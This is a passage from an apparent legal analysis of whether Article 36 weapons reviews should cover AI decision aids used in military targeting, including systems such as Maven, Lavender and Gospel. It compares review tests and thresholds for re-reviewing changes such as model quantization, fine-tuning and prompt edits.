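States write their own definitions of a weapon, and most of the definitions Biller and Schmitt collect depend on harm. The US Air Force defines a weapon as a device designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people, or to damage or disable property. An Australian guide includes intangible things such as computer code, but only if they are designed or intended to injure people or damage objects. Denmark's military manual also lists platforms and delivery systems. Nobody designs a decision aid to cause harm by itself, so it is hard to call one a weapon under the American or Australian definition.

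The term "weapon system" leaves more room for argument. The US Navy's handbook includes the components that a weapon requires for its operation. A 1979 US Army regulation, quoted by Buchan, more narrowly limited the term to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", such as projectiles, mines and explosives. Read literally, it would exclude even a gunsight. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the Army replaced this regulation in September 2019 with one that also covers cyber weapons. The old wording is therefore evidence only of how one service defined the term for forty years.

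The Netherlands and Switzerland ask whether a component is an integral part of the weapon. They would review a targeting sensor along with the missile system if the sensor came installed in it. Buchan applies the same idea to Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system, and treats all of it as a weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. An analyst who checks a list of suggested targets breaks that chain. But Maven puts target selection and the strike order in one interface, and the more closely software and weapon are joined, the harder it is to treat them as separate.

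Other American rules support both sides. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" (text annotated in Scharre, 2023). Air Force rules of 2018 state that cyber capabilities are not weapons but keep the legal review that an earlier instruction required for them (U.S. Air Force, 2011). That requirement covers tools for disrupting or manipulating an adversary's information, so it would not apply to a decision aid that processes its own side's information. Still, the Air Force rules show that a service can require legal review of something it does not classify as a weapon.

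The Pentagon's basic acquisition directive may also cover more than it once did. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, describes the current text as requiring both weapons and information systems, which include decision aids, to comply with the law of armed conflict. However, the review questions it lists are all about weapons, so they would be little help to a lawyer reviewing a decision aid.

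### Why the American definition does not settle Article 36

The American definitions explain the policy of a country that Article 36 does not bind. In its answers to SIPRI's questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although lawyers advise on them where appropriate. A state bound by Article 36 cannot adopt that limit, because the article covers means and methods as well as weapons. According to Biller and Schmitt, the negotiators recognized that including methods would be an important change in the law. An ICRC blog post (2022) uses the same text to question why legal debate focuses on weapons and so often neglects decision aids.

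A defender of the exemption can reply that "means" is largely another word for weapons. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol often uses it that way. In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, limits "means" to weapons, platforms and associated equipment "used directly to deliver force". The Australian guide defined "means" as weapons or weapon systems. The guide is better evidence than any American rule because Australia is a party to the Protocol and was interpreting its own obligation.

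But under this reading, the word "means" adds almost nothing. Biller and Schmitt themselves think the drafters wanted the terms read broadly. Australia's practice has also varied. Its 2005 instruction listed targeting devices among weapons, but it published a new guide in April 2024, so the older definition may not reflect its present view. Austria, another party, requires review of software used to conduct a cyberattack, according to its 2024 position in *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, a page from the NATO-affiliated research center CCDCOE. That wording does not settle whether software that only informs an attack needs review.

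The exemption is also hard to defend because the review duty covers methods of warfare as well as means. Biller and Schmitt point out that a method need not involve a weapon, since the Protocol treats starvation as one. An army's standing practice of building target lists with AI might therefore count as a method even if the software is not a means. McClelland (2003), who was then reviewing land equipment for the British Army, gives the best answer in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. He places tactics, procedures and rules of engagement outside the article because they depend on the operation. That reasoning applies to instructions to a particular unit on handling software suggestions, but less well to a practice that a whole force adopts before any operation.

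### Maps, spreadsheets and chatbots

If every tool that informs an attack needs a weapons review, lawyers will have to examine maps, weather forecasts, spreadsheets and email. Any of these can contribute to a disaster, as the outdated map of Minab showed. Review offices are small, and reviewing office software would leave them less time for missiles and mines. Commercial chatbots make the problem worse because their makers sell them for almost any task that involves text.

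McClelland would limit the duty according to what the software does. It would cover a system that analyzes target data and provides a "target solution", because such a system forms an integral part of the targeting decision, but not one that only passes data along or displays the positions of military units without altering the content. Buchan similarly excludes software that maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft navigate. Under this test, most maps and spreadsheets would not need review, but a spreadsheet with a formula that ranks targets would. That seems right, since a mistake in the formula could send aircraft to the wrong place.

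McClelland wrote long before language models, and some of their uses fall between his examples. A model that condenses forty intelligence reports into a paragraph does not propose a target, but it does alter the content by leaving details out. Those details could include a report of families sheltering in the basement.

General-purpose chatbots are harder still, because the same model can draft leave requests and rank targets. A reviewer could deal with this by examining each configuration instead of the product as a whole. A model is a targeting tool if it has access to a target database and instructions to rank the entries, but not if it is set up for a personnel office. This works only if the army also controls how people use the office version, because an officer could paste target data into it. The worry about overbreadth is a good reason to reject a rule that covers everything a commander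 reads, but a much weaker reason to reject one limited to software that proposes or ranks targets.

### The duties that apply without a review

Other legal rules would still apply to the use of decision aids if they fell outside Article 36. An attacker must still do everything feasible to verify a target. Biller and Schmitt add that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies even where a capability is neither a means nor a method of warfare. Schmitt notes that a state remains responsible for its soldiers' unlawful attacks even if they exceed their authority.

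Lawyers are also involved during operations. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and the United States has not objected to that article. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy is to provide advisers at every level of command, and certain senior commanders must have their plans and rules of engagement checked. In Israel, legal advisers verify both the facts behind a proposed attack and its lawfulness, according to an article in the law journal JUSTICE. These advisers may have current information, such as who entered a building that morning.

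Technical testing, the third safeguard, is less dependable than it sounds. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that developers have frequently sidelined or cut short testing and evaluation to field AI faster. It classes decision aids as weapon systems and finds that armed forces are getting them without the engineering checks that conventional weapons go through. Where that is true, a ministry can't cite testing as a reason to skip the legal review.

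### A change the commander does not know about

Suppose technicians replace the 16-bit model at headquarters with a 4-bit version overnight to free up computing power. The screen looks the same and nobody tells the commander. For illustration, assume that the share of wrong suggestions rises from 2% to 6%, and that 50 analysts together check 1,000 suggestions a week and catch nine out of ten mistakes. The model's weekly mistakes would then rise from 20 to 60, and the number the analysts miss would rise from two to six.

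The duty to verify targets still helps a lot here, since the analysts stop 54 wrong suggestions. But they are unlikely to notice that the model has become worse. Each analyst sees 20 suggestions a week, and the average number of wrong ones among them has risen from 0.4 to 1.2. Someone would have to add up the rejections across the whole staff to see the change.

Omissions are harder to catch. If the new version no longer shows a report that a clinic has moved into a building, the analyst has nothing on the screen to reject. The analyst might find the mistake by checking a separate list of protected sites or, given a reason to look, by searching the raw intelligence. The legal adviser reads the target file and may spot a contradiction in it, but if the file looks complete, the adviser can't tell from it that the model has changed.

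There may be no one legally at fault afterward. Feasible precautions are those practicable in the circumstances at the time. A commander who relied on a tool that had worked well for months, and who had no warning of the change, may have taken all of them and still hit the clinic. Investigators would then have to work out why the software left the report out, and *Beyond the Headlines* predicts that unexplainable AI will make such investigations harder.

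Testing could catch the problem before anyone is hurt, but only if someone repeats the tests on the 4-bit version, because the original results come from a model that the headquarters no longer uses.

A weapons review would not necessarily do better, since lawyers who had approved the 16-bit model a year earlier and never looked again would also have missed the change. A defender of the exemption can fairly say that the gap is the lack of a rule requiring technicians to report and retest every change, and that a ministry can issue one without calling the software a means of warfare. Engineers could then report that the error rate had tripled, but they could not decide whether an army may lawfully keep choosing targets with a model that is wrong 6% of the time. Neither precautions in a single attack nor advice on a single target file requires anyone else to decide this before the model goes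 into use.

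## The case for reviewing decision aids that shape targeting

A weapons review would require someone to make that decision before the model is used. Lawyers who favor such reviews argue that Article 36 already requires them, because it covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. They accept that targeting software injures nobody by itself, but it changes what a force can attack and how quickly, and they think this is enough to make the software a means of warfare or its use a method.

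Most of the support for this view comes from scholars. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that it is unclear how far Article 36 covers decision aids. They add that states and experts have not yet addressed the issue systematically.

### Equipment that affects the ability to attack

The argument begins with a 2003 article by McClelland, a British Army lawyer. In its definition of means, which Buchan uses, the test is whether an item has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. McClelland's example was a mine clearance vehicle, which he would include because it contributes directly to the force's ability to attack, even though it may raise no legal problem.

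The example of the mine clearance vehicle helps the case for reviewing software. The vehicle fires nothing, and commanders decide where to send it, but it lets the troops behind it attack across ground that was closed to them. A targeting program lets a force attack things that its analysts would have missed or found too late. If the vehicle's effect is direct, the program's effect seems at least as direct.

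McClelland drew the line for communications systems at software that works out a "target solution". He wanted the reviewer to understand both the science and its military use, because a reviewer needs both to tell whether a system has an offensive capability.

Boulanin and Verbruggen went further in a 2017 report on emerging technologies, which Buchan quotes. They would review a surveillance system if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Under this test, a system can qualify for review without proposing a target. For example, a program that counts the cars outside a building would qualify once targeting staff use the count.

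Buchan combines this test with McClelland's definition and concludes that decision aids are means of warfare if they inform targeting. In support, he cites a 2023 article on reviews of autonomous weapons by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Liivoja and Netta Goussac of SIPRI warn against an "overly narrow or legalistic approach" to deciding what needs review. They point to Copeland's "functional approach", in which the reviewer examines what a system does and whether international law regulates that function in any way. A program that ranks targets would clearly qualify for review, since the law heavily regulates the choice of what to attack.

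The functional approach avoids the dispute over the word "means", but it may lead a state to review more than the treaty requires. A reluctant government could then treat the extra reviews as optional. Buchan's argument is more demanding, because every party to the Protocol must review a means of warfare. Its weak point is its reliance on the word "direct", which comes from McClelland, not the treaty. McClelland wrote in a personal capacity, so a government could agree that "means" includes more than weapons and still draw the line elsewhere.

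### The Dutch and Swiss component test

The narrower Dutch and Swiss test is whether a part is integral to the weapon. It comes from a 2017 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. As Buchan quotes it, the paper extends the test to a sensor installed "perhaps as a critical component" of a missile system. Buchan applies the same reasoning to radars and software that are critical to enabling an attack.

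A missile's seeker easily meets this test, because the missile cannot find its target without it. A program on a headquarters server that suggests targets for any aircraft or gun within range probably does not. The program did not come with any of those weapons, and they all still work when the server is down.

Whether a decision aid counts as a component of a weapon can change even if its code does not. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defense system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. They also describe experimental programs that connect decision aids to fire-control systems, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. Software connected in this way looks much more like a component than the same software on an analyst's screen.

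The component test matters most for countries like the United States that review only weapons and weapon systems. A party to the Protocol cannot use it alone to decide what it must review, because a decision aid that fails the test can still be a means of warfare. The Dutch and Swiss governments left that possibility open, writing that what counts as means, apart from weapons, "is up for debate", according to a post on the ICRC's blog.

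### Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel

Buchan applies his argument to three systems that Israel reportedly used in its war with Hamas from 2023. He takes the facts from the magazine +972, Human Rights Watch and the *Guardian*. Article 36 does not bind Israel, so his conclusion matters mainly for parties to the Protocol that acquire similar software.

According to the +972 report that Buchan cites, Lavender combines data from different sources to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Analysts examine whether each person is a lawful target and pass their recommendations to senior intelligence officers, who make the final choice. Other officers then plan the attack and decide when, where and with what weapon to carry it out.

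Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, and Israel often pairs it with Lavender. Blanchard and Bruun add that it reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. The reported reason is that attacks on people at home are more effective than attacks on them in tunnels or bunkers. Operators decide whether, when and how to attack.

Gospel identifies buildings and other structures rather than people. The *Guardian* report describes a similar process, in which analysts vet the suggestions and senior officers decide. Blanchard and Bruun report that the system is geared toward making recommendations in rapid cycles, with little to slow the move from a suggestion to an attack. They warn that a system like this could come close to automating targeting decisions, even if a person formally remains in control.

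Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. McClelland's definition supports him, since it concerns what the equipment adds to a force and does not depend on who gives the order. A further, practical reason is that analysts who start from a list of marked men investigate different people from analysts who start from raw intelligence. They can strike a name off the list, but only after the software has directed their attention to that person.

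Where's Daddy? is the hardest of the three to classify. Its alert helps determine the time and place of the attack, but it does not choose the target, and a defender could say that it only passes on a phone's position, which McClelland would leave outside the article. At home, the target is likely to be with family and close to neighbors. The danger to them comes from the system's normal use and would remain if every location were correct, so a reviewer who measured only accuracy would miss it.

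Reviewing each system separately could also hide how their errors combine. If Lavender marks a schoolteacher by mistake and the analysts do not notice, Where's Daddy? may accurately lead the attack to the teacher's home.

Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey raise a difficult objection in their Perry World House article. They think Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They see a bigger problem in how forces use the systems, especially the speed and the volume of targets, than in the design. If that is right, a review of the software alone might have approved both systems and prevented little of the harm.

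### The use of a decision aid as a method of warfare

If using a decision aid counted as a method of warfare, the review would also cover speed and volume. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska develops this approach in a yearbook chapter, *Article 36* (2022). According to Buchan, she implies that decision aids can be means of warfare but concludes that being methods is enough to require review. In her post on the ICRC's blog, she argues that people and software produce hostilities together, because neither could achieve the same outcome alone.

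An army would be using a method of warfare if it built its target lists with software across the whole force, with a set number of analysts and a fixed approval procedure. This use of the software is "structural", a term Buchan takes from the Dutch and Swiss paper.

Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC considers decision aids integrated into weapon platforms to be means of warfare, and those that influence how forces use weapons to be methods. On that view, the use of a platform like Maven would mostly need review as a method. This would give the reviewer a reason to examine how many suggestions each analyst handles, who approves them and which other systems receive the results.

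This approach is harder to apply because a method has no delivery date to trigger a legal review. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven moved from video analysis into targeting through operators' own experiments. It would be difficult to say when that practice became a method of warfare. The approach works best where a headquarters writes the procedure down before its staff start using the software.

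Klonowska also proposes four criteria for deciding which items need review. In the chapter, an item must meet all of them:

- It poses a challenge to the application of international humanitarian law.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

Her list in the blog post is slightly different. She asks whether the item provides actionable information, meaning that it interprets or filters data instead of just displaying it, and whether the military intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. Her example is facial recognition software that compares faces from a drone camera with pictures of suspected terrorists and misidentifies certain women more often than other people. An army might run such software alongside operations to improve the software's accuracy. Once targeting decisions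 depend on it, the same bias could lead to unlawful attacks.

Requiring all four criteria means the duty does not cover every office program, which answers much of the worry that it is too broad. The criterion about legal risk is slightly circular, since a state needs a review to find out whether an item creates such a risk. It makes more sense to require only a plausible risk, which an official can judge from a description of the software.

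### Five tools under four tests

The table applies four tests to five tools that are not connected to a weapon. The tests are McClelland's test of direct impact, Boulanin and Verbruggen's test of use in targeting, the Dutch and Swiss component test, and Klonowska's criteria. Buchan himself excludes terrain maps, and the other answers follow from the wording of each test.

| Tool | Direct impact on offensive capability | Processes information used in targeting | Component of a weapon | Klonowska's criteria |
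|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | No | No, as Buchan applies the test | No | No |
| Supply planner | Arguable | Only if staff use it to choose weapons | No | Probably not |
| Target recommender | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civilian-harm estimator | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes in the blog post, doubtful in the chapter |
| General language model asked for courses of action | Yes, if it proposes targets | Yes, if targeting staff use the answers | No | Depends on the intended use |

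Targeting staff use terrain maps all the time, so a literal reading of Boulanin and Verbruggen's test could include them. Buchan's exclusion makes sense because a map shows the ground without drawing a conclusion about it. If mapping software also shaded each building by the likelihood that enemy troops were inside, it would be recommending targets.

**Supply planner.** Software that gets shells to the right battery arguably contributes as much to an attack as a mine clearance vehicle does, so McClelland's broad definition might cover it even though it produces no target solution. A more useful test is whether the planner affects the choice of weapon. Suppose it recommends a large bomb for a target beside an apartment block because the small ones are out of stock. Attackers must choose their weapons with a view to minimizing civilian harm, so this recommendation bears on a legal duty. Blanchard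 and Bruun list advice on a weapon's availability or suitability among the uses of decision aids in targeting.

A target recommender is the clearest case for review. Only the component test excludes it, and even that test would probably include it if engineers connected it to a weapon's fire control.

A civilian-harm estimator predicts how many civilians an attack would kill or injure. It affects which attacks go ahead, although its purpose is restraint and it is therefore awkward to describe as part of an offensive capability. If it predicts two deaths where there will be twenty, a commander may approve an attack that would otherwise have looked plainly disproportionate. It would be strange to leave the estimator out of a legal review that covers the software used to find targets.

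An accurate estimate of civilian harm meets only part of what the law requires. Dorsey (2025) traces the reliance on numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War and examines how AI may reshape judgments of proportionality. She argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and while they assess proportionality. When the estimate is low, a commander must still ask whether attacking at night would harm nobody.

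A planner might ask a general-purpose language model for three ways to take a bridge. One answer could be to cross the river upstream, and another to start by shelling the village that overlooks it. Only the second proposes a target, and nobody can tell from the question alone which kind the model will give. Some products have a clearer purpose. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American startup that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a target, purportedly trained on data that included military doctrine and humanitarian law. A model bought for office work might not meet Klonowska's test of intended use, yet could be used in a planning cell a month later.

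The most workable test would cover any tool that turns information into a conclusion about what to attack, which weapon to use or how much civilian harm to expect. That includes the target recommender and the harm estimator, as well as the planner and the language model when staff use them for those purposes. The test excludes the map, is narrower than Boulanin and Verbruggen's wording, and applies whether or not the software is connected to a weapon.

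### What a reviewer would ask

Judging whether a tool makes it more difficult to attack lawfully is harder than deciding that the tool needs review. For a decision aid, that judgment requires examining both the tool's mistakes and how people respond to them.

McClelland sensibly judges a weapon's accuracy by its purpose, since nobody can expect an artillery shell to be as precise as a sniper rifle, and he would also consider the available alternatives. The alternative to a decision aid is usually a team of analysts working without one. McClelland describes how armed forces model new equipment in a series of scenarios and compare it with the equipment it will replace. A ministry could run a similar comparison by giving analysts past cases whose facts are now known, to assess with and without the software.

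The reviewer should ask for error rates by type of target, because an overall rate can hide the dangerous mistakes. Suppose a program suggests 900 armored vehicles and 100 buildings as targets, and is wrong about 1% of the vehicles and 20% of the buildings. It then makes 29 mistakes in 1,000 suggestions, an error rate of 2.9%. A reviewer who saw only that rate might approve both uses, but the breakdown supports approval for vehicles alone. Klonowska's example of facial recognition suggests also breaking down the errors by sex and other characteristics of the people in the images.

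Programs that search for a few fighters among many civilians need another check. A system might examine 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. If it marks 95% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians, its list will contain 1,900 fighters and 1,960 civilians, despite these low error rates. The reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the marked people are fighters, as well as what share of the fighters the system finds.

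Analysts are supposed to remove the wrong names, so the reviewer also has to ask how well they do this. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (Klonowska 2026), which draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, stresses how hard it is to verify every output. It also reports that armed forces struggle to interpret confidence scores, which are meant to show how likely an output is to be correct. Some have experimented with preset thresholds so that users do not reject the system.

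A confidence score is also a poor substitute for a legal judgment. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Klonowska warns that the scores do not translate directly into this doubt. A score of 90% may mean little if the commander knows that refugees arrived yesterday but the system's data does not include their arrival. The reviewer should find out who set the threshold, why they chose it and what analysts can see below it.

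A trial could measure how well analysts check the system's suggestions. The testers might mix 50 suggestions they know to be false into a normal day's work and count how many the analysts reject. If the analysts caught 45 with ten minutes for each suggestion but only 20 with one minute, the reviewer could require a minimum checking time. Such a trial would address Blanchard and Bruun's concern that operators may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends. The Netherlands has told UN talks on autonomous weapons that "meaningful human control" should play an important role in Article 36 reviews. The same principle applies to decision aids, where human checking is the main safeguard.

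The software may also make lawful attacks easier. Klonowska finds that statistical errors can lead a force to misidentify targets, but that AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can widen what counts as reasonable in judging proportionality. For instance, a commander might learn that hitting a power line would also shut down a hospital's water pump. The reviewer should therefore compare the whole targeting process with and without the tool. The comparison should include any rise in the number of attacks, because a lower error rate can still mean more civilian deaths if the force attacks five times as often.

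Buchan suggests strict conditions when the evidence is weak, such as limiting a system to defense or to stable environments, or requiring direct human control. Requiring human control adds little for a decision aid, which already leaves the decision to a person. A useful condition would specify what that person must do, such as opening the raw intelligence behind each suggestion or checking a current list of hospitals and schools. For a system like Where's Daddy?, the reviewer could prohibit alerts at family homes.

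The reviewer must also consider deception. Buchan gives the example of an adversary who changes the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. The system might pass every ordinary test and still fail when someone tries to fool it.

Many decision aids rely on surveillance of whole cities, which may raise human rights problems that weapons lawyers rarely meet. Buchan notes that such surveillance raises unsettled questions about the right to privacy in war, including whether it applies abroad and to combatants. States party to the European Convention on Human Rights also have to consider the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance. A reviewer could approve a program's accuracy and still object to how the state collected the data it uses.

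Reviewers may struggle to get the evidence they need. Goussac and Liivoja explain in their Lieber Institute article that companies may hold much of the performance data and that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it. The software may also change during the review. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers working alongside commanders constantly update the interface, data and models, and that the updated systems "usually cannot be adequately tested".

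## The case for a new review only after a material change

If engineers update a targeting program every week, a state has to decide which updates its lawyers must review. Buchan argues that only a material change, one large enough to make the program legally a new item, requires another review. Several official texts come close to this view, though they differ on what kind of change matters.

The argument rests on the word "new" because Article 36 does not mention modifications. Once a reviewed system is in service, the state must assess its lawfulness again only if an update makes the system new. Any other update can go straight to users, even if the original review is ten years old.

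A system can also need another review when the law changes, even if the software does not. Under Lawand's ICRC guide, the weapons to be reviewed include existing ones whose legality may be affected by a treaty the state has since joined. Buchan would require a new review whenever a state's international obligations change. Such a review could be needed if the current talks on autonomous weapons produce a treaty. But treaties change far less often than software, so most disputes will be about modifications.

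### Function, capability and the original description

Lawand's guide calls for review of an existing weapon that is "modified in a way that alters its function". The same sentence also covers any weapon that has passed a review and is "subsequently modified", with no condition about function. A government that wants a narrow duty could apply the condition to both cases. That reading is difficult to square with the rest of the guide, which calls for review of any proposed technical or field modification at the earliest stage and sets no minimum size for the change.

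The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations uses the phrase "significant changes", which Buchan adopts. This phrase refers to how much has changed, whereas the guide's first phrase refers to the weapon's purpose.

Britain's published threshold is lower. In 2016, the UK Ministry of Defence promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. A system's function is the job it does, and its capability is how much of that job it can do, or how well. If engineers enable a target recommender to search twice as much ground in an hour, its capability grows but its function stays the same. That change would require a new legal review under the British threshold but not under a test based on function.

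The American rule is in the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019). Under a clause quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), a review lapses if the fielded weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request". The Lieber Institute article on reviews at the tactical edge, by Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes the trigger for a new review differently, as a substantial change in the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

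Under the Army's wording, the need for a new review depends heavily on how much detail the original request contained. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Army's 1979 rules called for developers to provide a general description of the weapon and its mission. A 2011 Navy instruction called for a list of all the parts, an account of how the weapon worked and a comparison of its accuracy with that of similar weapons. A new computer chip would be inconsistent with a full parts list but not with a general description. An office that wanted to avoid repeat reviews would therefore have a reason to keep its requests vague.

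Other Pentagon statements leave unclear whether every modification requires a new review. The department told SIPRI in 2017 that a modified weapon may need one "depending on the extent of the modification". McKee and Colclough describe its current law-of-war directive as requiring review of all new or modified weapons, with no mention of extent.

### Strike-back software and a lighter drone

Buchan leaves reviewers to judge case by case whether a change is material. He argues that, under his test, states do not have to carry out the continuous review that some states and scholars propose for AI systems throughout their service life. He cites the British statement in support, although its wording covers any change in use or capability, however small.

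His example of a material change is cyber-defense software that engineers alter to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. The original reviewer had little reason to ask whom the software might harm outside the state's own systems, but the modified version could damage a computer that the enemy shares with a hospital.

Buchan's example of an immaterial change is a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel, since it functions much as before. That seems right, but a drone that burns less fuel can fly farther or stay longer over a town. On a literal reading of the British text, its capability has changed, so it needs a further review. The two thresholds therefore give different answers even in a case he treats as easy.

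Ronald Alcala, a West Point professor who wrote the Lieber Institute article on field-modified weapons, proposes a more detailed test, which would require a new national review if a modification changes a weapon's mission or purpose or significantly alters its performance. Making a submachine gun more durable or modestly extending a howitzer's range would not require a new review, but altering an artillery round so that it scatters submunitions would. Because it includes performance, Alcala's test suits software better than one based on function alone, as a target recommender may do the same job much worse after an update.

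Alcala also discusses the hand grenades that Ukrainian soldiers have fitted with 3D-printed fins and dropped from commercial drones. Even if the grenade is still legally the same weapon, dropping it from the air may be a new method of warfare. Similarly, an army could leave its target recommender unchanged but start using it in a way that needs review.

The practical case for a threshold is that armies at war have to adapt quickly. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks and autonomous targeting systems stop recognizing them. Engineers may need to update the software within hours. McKee and Colclough fear that a central review office could not keep up, and Alcala thinks that requiring a full national review of every field modification would be unrealistic for most states. Delaying an update can also harm civilians if it corrects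 a dangerous mistake.

However, a repeat review can be quick. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog. Alcala quotes him as saying that in urgent cases, when a weapon had already passed a review, lawyers gave an oral opinion and followed it with a written one within a day or two. This suggests that lawyers could handle an occasional urgent update, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep up with software that changes every week, especially if they must first wait for test results.

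### Five changes to a target recommender

Suppose a state has reviewed a target recommender that ranks buildings and vehicles for analysts to check. It runs as a 16-bit model on a server at headquarters. The table tests five later changes against four thresholds: the guide's phrase about function, the material-change test in both Buchan and the *Tallinn Manual*, the British wording, and the US Army's clause. It leaves out the guide's broader phrase, which would cover every modification.

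| Change | Altered function | Significant or material change | Any change in use or capability | No longer the system described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another chip | No | Only if the results differ significantly | If speed, results or place of use change | If the request specified the chip |
| Cut from 16-bit to 4-bit precision | No | Unclear without tests | Yes if the model moves to a field laptop; otherwise depends on results | If the request specified the precision, or the capability changes |
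| Fine-tuning on data from a new theatre | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Vendor's update | If it adds a task | If it replaces the model or adds a task | If it changes what the system can do | If it replaces the model or adds a task |
| Rewritten instruction prompt | If it adds a task | If it adds a task or greatly loosens the criteria | If it changes the task or the results | If it changes the task described |

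Most technicians would treat new servers with a different chip as maintenance, and the change looks as harmless as the lighter drone Buchan discusses. Under his test, it would require a new review only if someone found that the new chip produced significantly different recommendations.

If the army sends the lower-precision 4-bit model forward on a laptop, its use has changed, because fewer analysts may be available to check the suggestions. The British wording would then require a new review, without anyone having to measure whether the model's recommendations have changed. If the army uses the 4-bit model at headquarters to free up memory, the need for a new review depends on whether the recommendations have changed.

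Fine-tuning for a new theatre should trigger a review. The training is meant to change what the model recognizes, but a test based on function would miss that change because the model still ranks targets. Buchan warns that systems trained on limited data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Even good training data can cause new mistakes. A model that has learned to recognize tanks covered in tires might start to pick out farm machinery parked beside a tire dealer. McKee and Colclough do not say when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a legal review, but they urge the Army to decide. Using the old model in the new theatre without retraining would also be a change in use.

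A vendor's update could fix the login screen or replace the model. The state cannot apply any of the thresholds until it knows which. It should not take the vendor's word that an update is minor, just as it should not take the vendor's word that a weapon is lawful. If the update replaces the model, the state should review the system again, because the evidence behind the first review came from a model with different weights.

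**A rewritten prompt.** Editing the prompt may be the easiest way to change what the system does, though few people would think of it as modifying a weapon. Suppose the old prompt asked the model to describe how each building was used, and the new one asks it to rank the buildings as targets. The software now has a new function, like the cyber-defense program that gained the ability to strike back. A smaller edit can also matter. If the prompt used to require two independent sources for each suggestion and now requires only one, the function is unchanged, but analysts will receive suggestions backed by less evidence. Both edits should go to the reviewer, but a request for shorter sentences normally should not.

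### Who would have to notice

Under Lawand's guide, the authority responsible for a modification must submit it for review. The guide also suggests that reviewers could have the power to act on their own initiative. This works well when a project office redesigns a missile. With the target recommender, the people who know about a change may be server technicians, the engineers who compress the model, a data team in the new theatre, the vendor's staff or an officer who edits the prompt, and some of them may never have heard of Article 36.

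British reviewing lawyers are in constant contact with procurement teams. Even when they decide that a piece of equipment needs no review of its own, they consider whether it affects another system enough that the other system needs a new review, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A new server, for example, could lead them to consider whether the target recommender needs a new review. But the lawyers can only consider changes they hear about, and a procurement team may not know that an officer has rewritten the recommender's prompt.

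Alcala would let legal advisers in the field make a preliminary check and refer doubtful modifications to the national authority. He finds some support in the *Tallinn Manual*, most of whose experts thought a commander's legal adviser could stand in for a formal review of a cyber capability. A field lawyer who sees a grenade with fins can ask what has changed, but will see nothing unusual when a 4-bit model replaces a 16-bit one behind the same screen. Buchan doubts that advisers on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or be able to reach the experts who do.

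The duty to report a change therefore has to fall on whoever makes it. Technicians and prompt writers could record every change in a log that the reviewing lawyer can read, and a contract could require the same of the vendor. They should only have to report that a change happened, without deciding whether it is material.

### Changes that only a test can measure

The main objection to the material-change threshold is that nobody can reliably tell from a description how much a change has altered a learned model. A lawyer who reads that a model's weights are now stored in 4 bits instead of 16 cannot tell from that whether the model mistakes more clinics for barracks. By contrast, an engineer can calculate how much farther a lighter drone will fly, and a programmer can read the code that lets defensive software enter another network. For a learned model, the lawyer needs test results to decide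 whether a new review is necessary, but none of the four thresholds expressly requires a test before someone decides against a review.

Comparing only overall accuracy can also make a material change look trivial. Suppose engineers test the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the recommender on 1,000 sites, 100 of which are clinics or schools. Each version misidentifies 50 sites, so both are 95% accurate. But the 16-bit version labels five of the clinics and schools as military, while the 4-bit version mislabels 25 of them that way.

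The best reply starts from another part of Lawand's guide, which calls for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's operational performance or effects, both during procurement and afterward. The guide also says reviewers should be able to order any tests they need. A state could build on this by requiring engineers to repeat a fixed set of tests after every change and bringing in the lawyers only when the results exceed limits set in the original approval. For the recommender, one limit might be mislabeling five of every 100 clinics and schools. The 4-bit version would exceed that limit and go to the reviewer. A version that passed could enter service with a short record of the results, much as Britain records its decisions that no review is necessary. Changes to the system's task or place of use would still go to the lawyers whatever the tests showed.

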